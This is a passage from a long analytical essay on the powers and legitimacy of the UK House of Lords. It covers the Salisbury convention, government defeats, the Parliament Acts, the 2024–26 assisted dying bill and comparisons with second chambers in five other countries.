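Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, has long wanted to replace the Lords with a senate of the nations and regions, whose members might include the mayors of England's large city regions. During his by-election campaign that spring, he told PoliticsHome that he could not justify "half of our national legislature being unelected", or a House with more than 800 members (*Andy Burnham Says He Is “Not Going To Hold Back”*, 2026). He suggested starting with indirect election, linked to a general election and possibly as early as 2029.

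In July, 53 MPs and peers from several parties wrote to Burnham asking him to set up a national commission of citizens and constitutional experts to consider how a new chamber would work. The government replied that it had already removed the hereditary peers and that Burnham had a long-term commitment to replace the House, as PoliticsHome's *MPs And Peers Urge Burnham To Launch National Commission On Lords Reform* (2026) reports. Simon Opher, a Labour MP who helped to organise the letter, was still pressing for action on 30 October in *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue* (2026). A week earlier, Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, a Welsh nationalist and the youngest member of the Lords, had been due to present a bill to overhaul the chamber. Mortimer's *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire* (2026) notes that some Conservatives had objected to the bill at its first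 reading, which is normally a formality.

Lord Forsyth, a former Conservative minister, became Lord Speaker, the House's presiding officer, earlier in 2026. He argued against an elected senate on the eve of Burnham's premiership, and Paterson (2026), in *Andy Burnham’s Lords reforms could ‘blow a constitutional fuse’*, reports his three main objections. He doubted that elections would attract people with the same expertise. He thought elected members might neglect the detailed revision of bills in favour of constituency work and publicity. He also asked whether they would accept that the Commons must have the final say, or would try to block bills and produce the deadlock common in the US Congress.

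His evidence for the present House was that it had agreed more than 2,000 changes to bills in the 2024–26 session. That number measures how much the House revises bills, but not how much of the revision depended on its members being unelected, because ministers propose many of the amendments that the Lords accept. Horne (2026), in *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, offers better support from his experience as a legal adviser to committees of both Houses. He found that constituency work and party pressure left MPs less time for close scrutiny, and elected senators might face the same demands.

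Whether an elected senate would cause deadlock depends on its design. If the limits in the Parliament Acts applied to it, senators would have no veto, but they might use their delaying power far more often than appointed peers do. Indirect election would reduce that risk somewhat, since the public would not have voted for individual senators.

Forsyth proposed to reform appointments instead. An independent body could vet the parties' nominees and seek a better geographical balance, and prime ministers could accept a limit on the number of peers they create, either voluntarily or by law. Voluntary limits have a poor record. Theresa May promised restraint in 2018 and kept to it, appointing 46 peers in three years, but Karsunke found that her successors returned to higher rates and that Starmer had appointed 96 by the spring of 2026. Burnham's government nominated Anas Sarwar, the outgoing leader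 of Scottish Labour, within weeks of taking office. The Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, criticised the nomination as a return to the old way of doing politics.

The public would support a limit. In polling by YouGov and the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London, 79 per cent favoured restricting the prime minister's power to appoint peers, and 71 per cent wanted the Lords to be no larger than the Commons. A legal limit would also rule out a mass creation of peers like the one Asquith threatened.

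## What the Lords can still do, and how far it holds back

In 2026 the House of Lords can still hold up most bills for about a year. It can also veto a bill to postpone an election and reject many of the detailed rules that ministers make under existing Acts. Peers seldom use these powers to the full. *Making the law*, a chapter of the 2000 report by Lord Wakeham's royal commission, explains that the formal balance of power between the chambers is "only part of the story" because peers observe conventions that limit their use of these powers.

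### The Salisbury convention

The best known of these conventions, the Salisbury convention, dates from 1945, when Labour had a large majority in the Commons but only about sixteen peers. It is named after Viscount Cranborne, later the fifth Marquess of Salisbury, who led the Conservative peers. In August he told the Lords that Labour had put its proposals to the voters and could fairly claim a mandate for them. Antoine quotes his view that it would be "constitutionally wrong" for the Lords to oppose those proposals so soon after the election. Some writers add the name of Viscount Addison, who led the Labour peers.

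Cranborne's grandfather, the third Marquess, had argued that peers could reject a bill until ministers won a mandate for it. Cranborne accepted that Labour already had a mandate for everything in its manifesto. The peers remained free to reject other bills, as they did with the Parliament Bill in 1948 and 1949.

The convention had no agreed wording until 2006, when a committee of both chambers, the Joint Committee on Conventions (2006), wrote one. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Salisbury-Addison Convention* reprints it. When a government bill carries out a manifesto promise, the Lords should:

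- give it a second reading;
- not pass "wrecking amendments", which would change what the manifesto intended;
- send it to the Commons in reasonable time for MPs to consider the bill and any changes the peers propose.

This leaves peers free to amend a manifesto bill and to dispute what the manifesto promised. In 2005 Labour promised identity cards, "initially on a voluntary basis" as people renewed their passports. Its bill then required anyone renewing a passport to join the scheme. Peers called this compulsion and repeatedly voted against it until ministers agreed in 2006 that people could opt out of having a card for the first few years.

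The joint committee found that the convention had grown since 1945. It had begun as an understanding between two parties, but the whole House now recognised it. Peers had also largely stopped refusing a second reading to any government bill, whether or not the manifesto mentioned it. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn notes that the committee thought this change justified a new name. The committee suggested the "Government Bill Convention", which never caught on. The committee declined to say how many weeks or months "reasonable time" allowed.

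Some peers doubted whether the convention should survive the removal of most hereditary members in 1999. In February 2000 Lord Campbell of Alloway asked the Leader of the House, Baroness Jay, whether it was in "suspended animation", as Hansard records. She had already told him that the government saw no need to change it, because voters elected the Commons and not the Lords. That reason still applied after 1999, since life peers were also unelected. Liberal Democrat peers objected to the convention after the 2005 election because they did not accept that Labour's majority, won with about 35 per cent of the vote, amounted to a mandate.

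The convention is harder to apply to coalitions. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats wrote their joint programme after the 2010 election, so nobody had voted for it. In 2014 the House of Lords Constitution Committee concluded that the convention did not strictly cover such an agreement, though the committee treated promises differently if they had appeared in every coalition party's manifesto.

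The committee returned to the subject in 2017, after Theresa May's Conservatives lost their majority. A minority government's bill reaches the Lords from the Commons only after MPs from other parties have voted for it or let it pass. Peers can therefore defer to the elected chamber without deciding what the voters meant, even though a party arguably has no mandate if most MPs belong to its opponents. Ministers told the committee that they could not assert the convention, since it was for the House to follow it "as it feels it should".

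### Delegated legislation and the tax credits vote

Peers have more legal power over delegated legislation than over bills. Where an Act requires both chambers to approve ministers' rules, the Commons cannot overrule a refusal by the Lords. Neither chamber can normally amend the rules, so peers who dislike one detail must accept or reject the whole. Ministers can put forward a new version after a defeat. In 1968 the Lords rejected an order imposing sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, then passed an almost identical one a month later.

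The peers have used their veto over delegated legislation only a few times since the Second World War. The joint committee of 2006 found that neither chamber regularly rejected such legislation, but that either might do so in exceptional circumstances.

In September 2015 the Commons voted by 325 to 290 to approve regulations cutting tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families with children. The cuts would have saved about £4.4 billion in the following year. On 26 October the Lords defeated a Liberal Democrat motion to reject the regulations outright, by 310 votes to 99. The peers then voted by 307 to 277 not to consider the regulations until ministers had responded to an analysis of who would lose money. They also voted, by 289 to 272, that ministers must first produce a scheme to protect existing claimants in full for at least three years.

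Ministers protested that the Lords should not block a financial measure. Their opponents replied that the government had chosen to make the cuts through regulations, which the Tax Credits Act 2002 required both chambers to approve. Regulations were quicker to get through the Commons, but the Lords could block them. If ministers had instead put the cuts in a bill that the Speaker certified as a money bill, the Lords could have delayed it for only a month.

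George Osborne, the finance minister, abandoned the cuts a month later. Many Conservative MPs had also been uneasy about them, so the peers were not solely responsible. The prime minister, David Cameron, asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative Leader of the Lords, to review the chamber's powers. In December 2015 Strathclyde offered three options. Parliament could remove the Lords from the process, the two chambers could write down a convention of restraint, or a new Act could let the Commons overrule a rejection by voting again. He recommended the new Act. Ministers said in November 2016 that they would not introduce one for the time being but might reconsider if peers did not show restraint.

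The veto is therefore less secure than it looks, because the Commons could abolish it in little more than a year with a bill passed under the Parliament Act procedure. If peers rejected ministers' rules every month, a government would have good reason to introduce such a bill.

### How often governments lose

The Lords votes against the government on bills far more often than on delegated legislation. UK Parliament's *Government defeats in the House of Lords* (2024) counts the defeats in each session since 1975. Because sessions vary in length, the last column below divides each total by the government's time in office during the period.

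| Period | Government | Defeats | Defeats a year, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1975 to April 1979 | Labour | 240 | 71 |
| May 1979 to March 1997 | Conservative | 241 | 13 |
| May 1997 to November 1999 | Labour | 70 | 28 |
| November 1999 to April 2010 | Labour | 458 | 44 |
| May 2010 to March 2015 | Conservative and Liberal Democrat | 100 | 21 |
| May 2015 to May 2024 | Conservative | 578 | 64 |
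| July 2024 to January 2026 | Labour | 111 | 74 |

Before 1999 the Lords defeated Labour governments much more often than Conservative ones. The Labour government of the 1970s lost almost as many votes there in three and a half years as the Conservatives lost in the next eighteen. Critics of the Marquess of Salisbury had said much the same of the Lords in the 1890s.

After the hereditary peers left, no party had a majority, and a government of either party could lose a vote if the opposition joined with Liberal Democrats or crossbenchers. Labour governments' rate of defeat rose by more than half, and the rate for Conservatives governing alone rose almost fivefold, from 13 defeats a year before 1997 to 64 after 2015. The coalition of 2010 to 2015 lost less often because its two parties had many more peers than Labour.

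The figure for 2024 to 2026 is incomplete. By January 2026 the government had lost 111 votes, with at least four months of an unusually long session left, according to Elgot's *Lords at war*. The record for one session was 128, under Boris Johnson in 2021–22, a session of less than a year. On 27 April 2026, two days before the 2024–26 session closed, the peers defeated the government again, voting by 316 to 165 to insist on changes to a schools bill, according to UK Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026).

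Elgot also reports that a Labour adviser heard two Conservative peers in a canteen agree to slow down all the government's bills to win concessions over the removal of the hereditary peers, though this is one side's account. A Conservative former minister wrote in PoliticsHome that Labour had won more than half the votes in which parties told their members how to vote, whereas the Conservatives had won fewer than a third in their last session in office. If those shares are right, Labour's high total of defeats is partly due to the number of votes its opponents called.

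### What happens after a defeat

Counting defeats shows how often peers disagree with ministers, but not how often they get their way, since the Commons can reverse most defeats within days. To measure that, Meg Russell, a political scientist who directs the Constitution Unit, and her colleague Maria Sciara followed the government's defeats on bills after the 1999 reform through the later stages. They compared each final Act with what the peers had voted for, and judged whether the Lords had won, lost or reached a compromise. They reported in 2008 that ministers had substantially accepted about four in ten defeats.

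Four in ten is a high figure for a chamber that the Commons can overrule, but peers could not necessarily win that often on any issue they chose. They pick issues on which they expect support from MPs or the public, and they often give way after a single exchange with the Commons. The study's method also does not count concessions that ministers make to avoid a vote. Russell and Daniel Gover later traced more than 4,000 proposed amendments to twelve government bills in a wider study. They found that many of the changes ministers made in their own names had begun as proposals from other members of either chamber.

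Sometimes a defeat in the Lords leaves the Commons with nothing to reverse. In January 2022 the government lost 14 Lords votes in one day on a policing bill, the most since 1999. Russell told PoliticsHome that ministers had introduced a large amount of new material, including new criminal offences, after the bill had passed the Commons. When the peers rejected those clauses, MPs had no text of their own to restore, and the government had to put the proposals in another bill.

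Russell also asked whether peers felt more entitled to resist once most hereditary members had gone. In the years after 1999, she and her colleagues surveyed members of the Lords, MPs and the public about the chamber's legitimacy and when it could properly vote against a government. Peers tended to think the reform had made their House more legitimate, and Russell concluded that this had made them more confident. The rise in defeats fits her account, but the reform also removed some 300 Conservatives, which made it easier to form a majority against a Conservative government. The survey cannot show how many of the later defeats came from peers' confidence and how many from the new party balance, because both changed on the same day.

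### The Acts of 1991, 1999 and 2000

The Commons has rarely had to use the Parliament Act procedure to get its way. Governments used it for two Acts in 1914 and for the Parliament Act in 1949, and then not for more than forty years. After that they used it for three more Acts, and then for the Hunting Act of 2004.

The War Crimes Act 1991 allowed British courts to try people living in Britain for killings committed as war crimes in Germany or German-held territory during the Second World War. Many peers thought fair trials were impossible after almost fifty years, and the Lords twice refused the bill a second reading. The Act is the only one that a Conservative government has passed using the Parliament Acts.

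The European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 introduced proportional representation for choosing Britain's members of the European Parliament. Labour's manifesto had promised a proportional system, but the bill made voters choose a party's whole list of candidates, and the peers insisted that voters be able to choose between individuals. The bill died at the end of the 1997–98 session. When it came back, the peers rejected it at second reading within weeks. A long debate would have delayed it more, but the quick rejection let it become law in January 1999, in time for that June's elections.

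The Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 lowered the age of consent for sex between men in Great Britain from 18 to 16, the same as for everyone else. The Lords rejected the bill at second reading in 1999. The following year, the session ended before they had finished considering it, so the bill counted as rejected again and became law that day.

The procedure affects what ministers and peers agree to even when nobody uses it. Peers who know that a government can wait a year have little to gain from refusing its bill altogether, so they settle for whatever concessions they can get. A government that cannot wait will offer them some. The seven Acts passed under the procedure in more than a century are the cases in which this bargaining failed.

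In the 1970s the peers and the Labour government bargained over two bills, one on trade unions and another to nationalise the aircraft and shipbuilding industries. The peers held up both, and the government brought them back in the following session, when it could have passed them without the Lords. The peers then let them through, and ministers gave up nationalising ship-repair firms to get the second bill passed quickly. Neither is therefore among the seven Acts passed without the Lords' consent. The Salisbury convention also keeps that number down, and nobody can say how many conflicts were avoided because of the convention and how many because the Commons could override the Lords.

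### The assisted dying bill

The hardest recent test of the delaying power came from a private member's bill, which is a bill introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. In October 2024 the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live get help to end their lives. The government took no side, and MPs voted as they wished.

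| Date | Commons vote | For | Against | Labour MPs in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | Second reading | 330 | 275 | 234 |
| 20 June 2025 | Third reading | 314 | 291 | 224 |
| 11 September 2026 | Second reading of the reintroduced bill | 270 | 286 | 191 |

The peers gave the assisted dying bill a second reading in September 2025 without a vote. According to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*, they then tabled more than 1,200 amendments and spent 14 days on the committee stage without finishing it. Unlike a government bill, a private member's bill cannot carry over into the next session, so this one lapsed when the session ended in April 2026.

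The bill was not a manifesto promise, so neither the Salisbury convention nor any wider duty of restraint required the peers to pass it, as the Hansard Society had advised. Such bills also usually run out of time. About 2,500 came before Parliament between 2010 and 2024, and 110 became law, according to PoliticsHome. Most of the others, unlike this one, never got through the Commons, so the comparison is not close.

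### How the Commons could have overruled the peers

In February 2026, with the bill running out of time, the Labour MP Simon Opher warned peers in the New Statesman that MPs would bring it back under the Parliament Act. "It will go through without their help," he said. The Act allowed this because the Commons had sent the bill to the Lords long before the first session ended, and the Lords, by failing to pass it, had rejected it as the Act defines rejection. More than a year had also passed since the Commons second reading.

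MPs therefore only had to pass the same text again and send it to the Lords at least a month before the new session ended, probably in the spring of 2027. Even if the peers proposed another 1,200 amendments and talked until the session ended, the bill would become law.

Nobody had used the procedure for a private member's bill, but the Leader of the Commons confirmed in June 2026 that it covered bills from backbenchers, as Parallel Parliament's *Progression of Bills through Parliament Debate* (2026) reports. The practical difficulty was time, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, argued that if MPs gave the bill another second reading, the government should find time for the remaining stages and could do so without taking a side. Julian Smith, a former Conservative chief whip, wrote on the website ConservativeHome that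 forcing the bill through would be "dangerous and divisive".

The rule that the text must stay the same caused more trouble. Lord Falconer, who sponsored the bill in the Lords, had tabled 77 amendments to improve it, but the House agreed to only three changes before time ran out. When Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, reintroduced the bill in 2026, she had to use the version of June 2025.

MPs could have sent the Lords a list of suggested amendments with the bill. England (2026) pointed out in *Must MPs choose between improving the assisted dying bill and using the Parliament Act?* that peers would have found a short list much harder to talk out than a thousand amendments, and that the Act obliges them to consider it. But the Lords has never accepted a suggested amendment. MPs also had to vote on the principle first, so on 11 September they were choosing whether to restart a bill that its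 own supporters wanted to change, without knowing whether they could change it.

MPs rejected the assisted dying bill by 16 votes. Pylas (2026), in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, called the result somewhat surprising, given that a majority of 23 had backed it the year before. Opher had misjudged the Commons, though not the law.

### Obstruction, or time to think again

Supporters of the assisted dying bill say that a few unelected members defeated it. At a Commons debate in June 2026, reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Progression of Bills through Parliament* (2026), the MP who opened it said that 1 per cent of peers had tabled 60 per cent of the amendments. In a House of about 850, that means eight or nine people tabled more than 700 amendments. One amendment would have required every applicant to take a pregnancy test, whatever their age or sex. The House debated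 the bill for 16 days, including the second reading, without holding a vote on it. The MP also quoted a journalist who opposed assisted dying but admitted that "my side won by cheating".

Opponents answer that the peers were doing their job. Meg Hillier, a senior Labour MP, said in the same debate that the bill had reached the Commons very fast, without enough preparation for such a change. Another MP said about 170 peers had real concerns about it. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer who spoke often in the committee debates, denied in a Hansard Society podcast that the debates were a filibuster, a deliberate attempt to talk the bill out. He thought the bill lacked safeguards and should never have been a private member's bill.

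Serious objections to the bill can explain the long debates but not the absence of votes. If most peers opposed the bill, they could have rejected it at second reading or voted to change it. The Constitution Society's *The Farcical Failure of the Assisted Dying Bill* observed during the debates that nobody knew whether a majority of the Lords was against it. Nobody found out, because the chamber's rules let a small group use up the time. In practice, that group gained the delaying power that the Parliament Acts had left to the House as a whole.

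Yet the Commons changed its decision when it had the chance, and a defender of the Lords can argue that this is the purpose of a delay. The Conservatives made that argument in 1948, when they wanted voters to have time to form an opinion. The strength of the argument here depends on why the votes changed.

Nugent (2026), who supports assisted dying, shows in *UK End of Life Bill falls* that opposition to the bill did not grow. Between the votes of June 2025 and September 2026, the number of MPs against it fell by five, while the number in favour fell by 44, including 33 from Labour. More than fifty Labour MPs missed the September vote, compared with about twenty at each of the earlier votes. Those who withdrew their support seem more likely to have been hesitant than to have turned against the bill.

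Several things could have caused it. Some MPs may have taken the objections raised in the Lords more seriously, or refused to vote for a text they could not amend. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, had urged caution and wanted to deal with palliative and social care first, according to *Assisted suicide bill set to be debated again* (Judge, 2026). He did not vote. Support had also been slipping before the bill reached the Lords, with the majority in favour falling from 55 to 23 between the first two votes. The figures don't show how much each of these mattered. The delay made the change of mind possible, but it also gave time for a change of prime minister, and MPs never received the amendments, debated and voted on by peers, that a revising chamber is supposed to give them.

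Opinion polls partly support both sides. The polling company More in Common found that 61 per cent of people supported legalising assisted dying and 14 per cent opposed it, and that most would think it wrong for the bill to run out of time in the Lords (More in Common's *Assisted Dying*). In another of its polls, which the campaign group Live Action publicised, only 29 per cent wanted the same bill back as soon as possible, while 53 per cent wanted either no bill or one with stronger safeguards. Only 34 per cent thought that the Lords should be unable to block laws that were not in the government's manifesto. People can favour assisted dying and still want a better bill, but MPs could not get one through the Parliament Act procedure without the peers' help.

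The peers who delayed the bill put their own chamber at some risk. Early in 2026, MPs argued in a motion that filibusters in the Lords strengthened the case for its "outright abolition", according to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*. The vote in September removed the immediate cause of the quarrel.

### When delay becomes a veto

The assisted dying bill fell early enough in the parliament for MPs to try again before an election. The Parliament Act procedure takes about thirteen months from a bill's second reading in the Commons, so if an election comes sooner, the peers can stop the bill by not passing it.

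If the Lords delay a bill past an election, the new Commons can finish the procedure, but only if it wants the bill. If *q* is the chance that it does, the bill fails with probability 1 − *q*. When the main opposition party has promised to drop the policy, *q* is little more than the government's chance of winning the election, so a government that expects to lose faces something close to the veto the Lords had before 1911.

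The parliament elected in 2024 must end by July 2029. A bill that has its Commons second reading after about June 2028 could not become law without the Lords' consent before then. Because prime ministers usually call elections early, and give little notice, the real deadline comes sooner and peers can only guess at it. Supporters of assisted dying would have to start again and would need two new sessions. If sessions keep to about a year, the one starting in 2027 is probably the last in which they could introduce a bill and still be sure of overruling the Lords before the election.

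Ministers become more willing to bargain as the deadline for passing bills approaches. Once a prime minister has called an election, Parliament usually sits for only a few more days, and the government and opposition agree which unfinished bills to pass. If the opposition will not accept a bill, the government has to drop the disputed clauses or let the bill lapse. A peer who asks for more time in those days is in effect refusing the bill, because it lapses if it is not passed before Parliament closes.

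## Did lack of legitimacy cost the Lords its power?

The House of Lords was unelected in 1711 as well as in 1911, so the usual explanation for its decline, that nobody had elected its members, cannot by itself explain why it lost its veto when it did. It also doesn't explain why governments left the chamber a power to delay, or why an unelected House still sits in 2026.

### The legitimacy explanation, step by step

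In full, the explanation has four steps:

1. The elected chamber's claim to speak for the country grows as more people get the vote.
2. The unelected chamber blocks something that voters care about.
3. The majority finds a lawful way round it.
4. The unelected members lose the will to resist.

The process can stop at any of these steps. It stopped at the second after the peers rejected Home Rule in 1893, because voters showed little sign of minding. It stopped at the third in 1907, because the Commons could only pass a resolution. The government found a way round the Lords only after the 1909 budget, when the King promised to create new peers.

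The fourth step fits 1911 badly if it means a loss of confidence. The 114 peers who voted against the government in the final vote were willing to resist, and many of those who stayed away detested the Bill. The peers gave way because they would otherwise have lost their majority as well as their veto. Loss of confidence better describes 1945, when the peers chose not to oppose Labour's manifesto although they could still have delayed each bill for two years.

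### Three parts of legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber defined legitimate power as power that people believe to be legitimate. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) rejects this definition because it reduces legitimacy to opinion and does not explain why opinion changes. He says it ultimately implies that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of bad public relations.

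Beetham divides legitimacy into three parts. Power is legitimate to the extent that:

- its holders gain and use it according to established rules, including unwritten ones;
- beliefs shared by the powerful and their subordinates can justify those rules;
- the subordinates show their consent through actions, such as voting or swearing allegiance.

In 1909 the peers' claim to legitimacy was strongest on the first part, because they broke no law by rejecting the budget. But Beetham counts conventions as rules, and the peers had never before rejected a whole year's finances, so their opponents could reasonably argue that they had broken the rules.

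The peers had a much weaker justification for their power. According to Beetham, power is justified only if people can believe that it comes from a rightful source, that its holders have suitable qualities, and that it serves a general interest. One of his examples is hereditary rule, which loses support when people stop believing that birth confers superior qualities. He calls the result a "legitimacy deficit". The peers also found it hard to claim that they served a general interest while they obstructed only one party.

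The third Marquess of Salisbury tried to repair this weakness with a doctrine that based the veto on the authority of the voters rather than on birth. This worked well while the peers could say that voters had not yet decided. But it gave voters the final say, so after two elections in 1910 the peers had no good answer when Asquith said that the voters had decided.

Consent, the third part of Beetham's theory of legitimacy, was almost entirely missing, since no one voted for peers. The 1910 elections gave voters a chance to reject the chamber's powers. Most adults had no vote, but Beetham's theory can still treat those elections as significant because it requires consent only from the people whom a society regards as qualified to give it. The result was not overwhelming, however, since the two main parties tied in December.

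Beetham's account therefore explains why the Lords was open to attack, but not why it lost its veto in 1911. The chamber's legitimacy deficit had been growing since at least 1832, as more people got the vote, and such a slow change could as easily have ended the veto in 1894 or 1920.

### What makes a second chamber strong

Political scientists who compare second chambers have usually relied on two tests devised by Arend Lijphart. He asked how a second chamber's legal powers compare with those of the first, and how much its membership differs. He treated legitimacy as part of the first test, arguing that members who are not directly elected lack the standing to use their powers fully. He gave the UK 2.5 on a scale from 1 (a single chamber) to 4 (a strong second chamber).

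When most hereditary peers left in 1999, the Lords became more like the Commons, and by Lijphart's tests it should have become weaker. Another political scientist, Matthew Flinders, lowered Britain's score on those tests to 1.75. Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber?*, found that the Lords had become stronger. Peers had the same legal powers as before but used them more. She concluded that legitimacy is a matter of degree, and that a fairer balance between the parties can raise it without an election.

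Surviving members of the Labour cabinet of 1974 to 1979 told her that they had given the Lords little thought when they planned legislation. After 1997, ministers could not introduce a bill until they had explained in writing how they would get it through the Lords. This change began two years before the hereditary peers left, so their departure cannot be the whole cause. The public also seems to have judged the chamber partly by what it did. In a poll of May 2005, 66 per cent said that the Lords was at least sometimes justified in opposing a manifesto bill that lacked public support.

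Mueller, Vatter and Dick (2021), in *A new index of bicameralism*, tried to measure legitimacy directly. They gave the second chamber in each of 14 countries up to one point for how its members were chosen, up to one for the quality of its debates, and up to one for the absence of serious attempts to abolish or reform it.

| Second chamber | Selection | Debate | No major reform attempts | Total |
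|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Germany | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index is unsuitable for explaining why governments attack a chamber, because the last of its three measures takes a point off chambers that have been attacked. Other scholars also rank the same chambers differently. Mueller and colleagues discuss a 2017 index of ten European countries that put the House of Lords last, with 0.15 out of 1, and the Spanish Senate joint first, with 0.65. In their own index, Spain scores zero and the UK scores higher. Researchers have no agreed measure for testing whether low legitimacy makes a chamber lose power.

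### Rival explanations of 1911

The Conservative lead in the Lords gave Liberal and Labour prime ministers good reason to want a weaker House, whatever they thought of inheritance. The House lost powers or members in 1911, 1949, 1999 and 2026, each time under a Liberal or Labour government. The hereditary peers who belonged to no party did not offset the Conservative lead. There were 217 of them just before the 1999 Act, according to Russell, and a study of the 1988–89 session found that non-party members, including life peers, voted about 60 to 40 in favour of the Conservative government.

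The Lords' Conservative bias also explains the timing of its conflicts with governments fairly well. The Conservative lead became overwhelming in 1886, and each of the next two periods of Liberal government brought a serious conflict. Bias explains later reform less well. If it were the only grievance, governments should have lost interest in reform once the Conservatives lost their dominance in 1999, but Labour still removed the last hereditary members in 2026, when barely half of them were Conservatives.

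Bias and lack of legitimacy are hard to separate. A chamber that always obstructs the same party cannot easily claim to serve everyone, so bias was one reason the Lords lacked legitimacy in Beetham's sense.

The Irish members' demand for an end to the Lords' veto is a large part of the reason the Parliament Act passed. While the Liberals had a large majority of their own, they got no further against the Lords than a resolution. They passed the Act only after January 1910, when they needed Irish votes to stay in office. The Irish demand also explains why the Act replaced the veto with a power to delay, since that was enough to let Home Rule through.

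But Gladstone had depended on Irish votes in 1893 too, and the Lords kept its veto. The difference in 1909 was that the peers denied the government its revenue by rejecting the budget, which gave every Liberal a reason to fight, including those who cared little about Ireland. Irish bargaining also doesn't explain the Act of 1949, because most of Ireland had left the United Kingdom in 1922.

Britain had no entrenched constitution, meaning one that is harder to change than ordinary law, so an ordinary Act was enough to limit the Lords' powers. This had been true for centuries, so it cannot explain why the Lords lost power when they did. It does explain why one victory was enough. Asquith needed neither a referendum nor a two-thirds majority, and Attlee could shorten the delay in 1949 without the peers' consent.

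This explanation does not account for the Lords' survival, since a chamber with so little legal protection should have been easy to abolish. The Lords lasted partly because MPs could not agree on a replacement, and partly because many of them preferred a weak chamber to an elected rival. Its lack of legitimacy helped to preserve it, because peers who doubted their right to resist posed little threat to the Commons.

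**The King's choice.** If George V had refused to promise new peers in November 1910, an election would still have followed. His decision mattered because a refusal might have changed the result of that election or delayed the Parliament Act, though a delay of months is more plausible than one of decades. He also made his promise conditional on the voters giving the government an adequate majority. His decision was therefore one way the elected chamber's stronger claim took effect.

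The rival explanations explain the date and form of the change better than legitimacy does, but none of them makes legitimacy irrelevant. If voters had seen the peers as their protectors, as Salisbury hoped, the Unionists would probably have won in 1910, and neither the Irish members nor the King would have had the chance to end the veto.

### Five cases from other countries

Ministers chose the members of New Zealand's second chamber, the Legislative Council. NZHistory's *Legislative Council abolished* describes how the Council obstructed a new Liberal government in 1891, and how the governor refused to appoint the government's nominees until London ordered him to co-operate. After that the Council had little independence, and by the 1940s many people thought it served no purpose. A British law of 1857 had entrenched the existence of two chambers, but New Zealand gained full power over its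 constitution in 1947. The National Party promised abolition at the 1949 election, won, and appointed new members who had agreed to vote for it. NZHistory counts 29 of them. Te Ara's *Abolition of the Legislative Council* (2009) counts 26, and reports that all of them voted for the bill, which passed by a majority of ten. Without their votes it would have lost by 16. The *Legislative Council Abolition Act 1950* took effect on 1 January 1951. In 1952 a committee recommended a senate of 32 members that could delay bills for two months, but the government never created it.

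The second step of the legitimacy explanation did not happen here, because in 1950 the Council was not blocking anything that voters wanted. Sixty years of appointments had already made it harmless, and National abolished it because it did nothing.

South Africa's 1909 constitution entrenched the voting rights of non-white men in the Cape Province. By the 1950s the only ones still on the common electoral roll were some 40,000 people of mixed descent, whom the law called Coloured. To remove them, the government needed two-thirds of all the members of both chambers sitting together. *The Senate Farce*, a hostile account by the political journalist Uys, lists the attempts that failed between 1951 and 1954, two of them in the courts. In 1955 a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, according to *Upper House in Africa*, a news report from that May, or to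 90 by Uys's count. He also gave each province's majority party all of that province's elected Senate seats. The government had 94 MPs, and its senators rose from 30 to 78, which raised its share of a joint session from about 60 per cent to about 69 per cent. South African History Online records that Coloured voters then went on to a separate roll, from which they could elect four white representatives.

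Strijdom used much the same method Asquith had threatened to use, but he used it to take away people's right to vote. He succeeded without a better claim to represent South Africans, most of whom could not vote. Even a columnist on a pro-government newspaper wrote that nobody was in love with the Senate Act. The entrenched rule failed because it required a two-thirds vote of a body whose size an ordinary law could change.

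The agreement that ended white rule in Zimbabwe reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly, and ten of the 40 in the Senate, for members chosen by white voters or their representatives. For seven years only a unanimous vote of the Assembly could change this; after that, 70 per cent was enough. Politicsweb's *Zimbabwe's founding constitution* reprints the terms. By 1987 whites made up 1 or 2 per cent of the population. Ian Smith, the former prime minister of white-ruled Rhodesia, admitted to the Los Angeles Times that the reserved seats were "not a political force" and could never influence the government. In August 1987 the Assembly voted to abolish them. Robert Mugabe's party was two or three votes short of the 70 it needed, and four white independents made up the difference, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status*.

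The reserved seats were as hard to justify by population in 1981 as in 1987, so a change in their legitimacy does not explain when they were abolished. The timing followed from the law. The seats lasted as long as a single member could block their abolition, and they were abolished within months of that rule being relaxed. Abolition still needed a vote, which any 31 members could have blocked. The 20 white members and the 13 from the main black opposition party would have been enough, but most of the white members no longer thought the seats worth defending.

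Canada's prime ministers choose the members of its Senate, which has 105 seats and can legally veto almost any bill but rarely does. In 1988 its Liberal majority held up a free-trade agreement with the United States until an election, then passed it after the Conservative government won, much as Salisbury would have advised. In January 1991 a government bill on abortion failed there on a tied vote. The constitution allows a government to add no more than eight extra senators. Only Brian Mulroney has used that power, in 1990, to get a new sales tax through. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Parliament would need the consent of all ten provinces to abolish the Senate, and of seven provinces with half the population to change its powers or introduce elections.

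Australian voters elect their Senate, which can reject spending bills. In October 1975 the opposition used its majority there to hold up the money that Gough Whitlam's Labor government needed to keep running. It had the votes partly because the Queensland government had filled a dead Labor senator's seat with an opponent of Whitlam. On 11 November the governor-general, the monarch's representative, dismissed Whitlam and made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, prime minister until an election. Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the lower house that December. The Senate kept its power over spending, which only a referendum could remove. Between 1901 and 2023 Australians approved eight of the 45 constitutional changes that governments put to them.

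### Which chambers kept their powers

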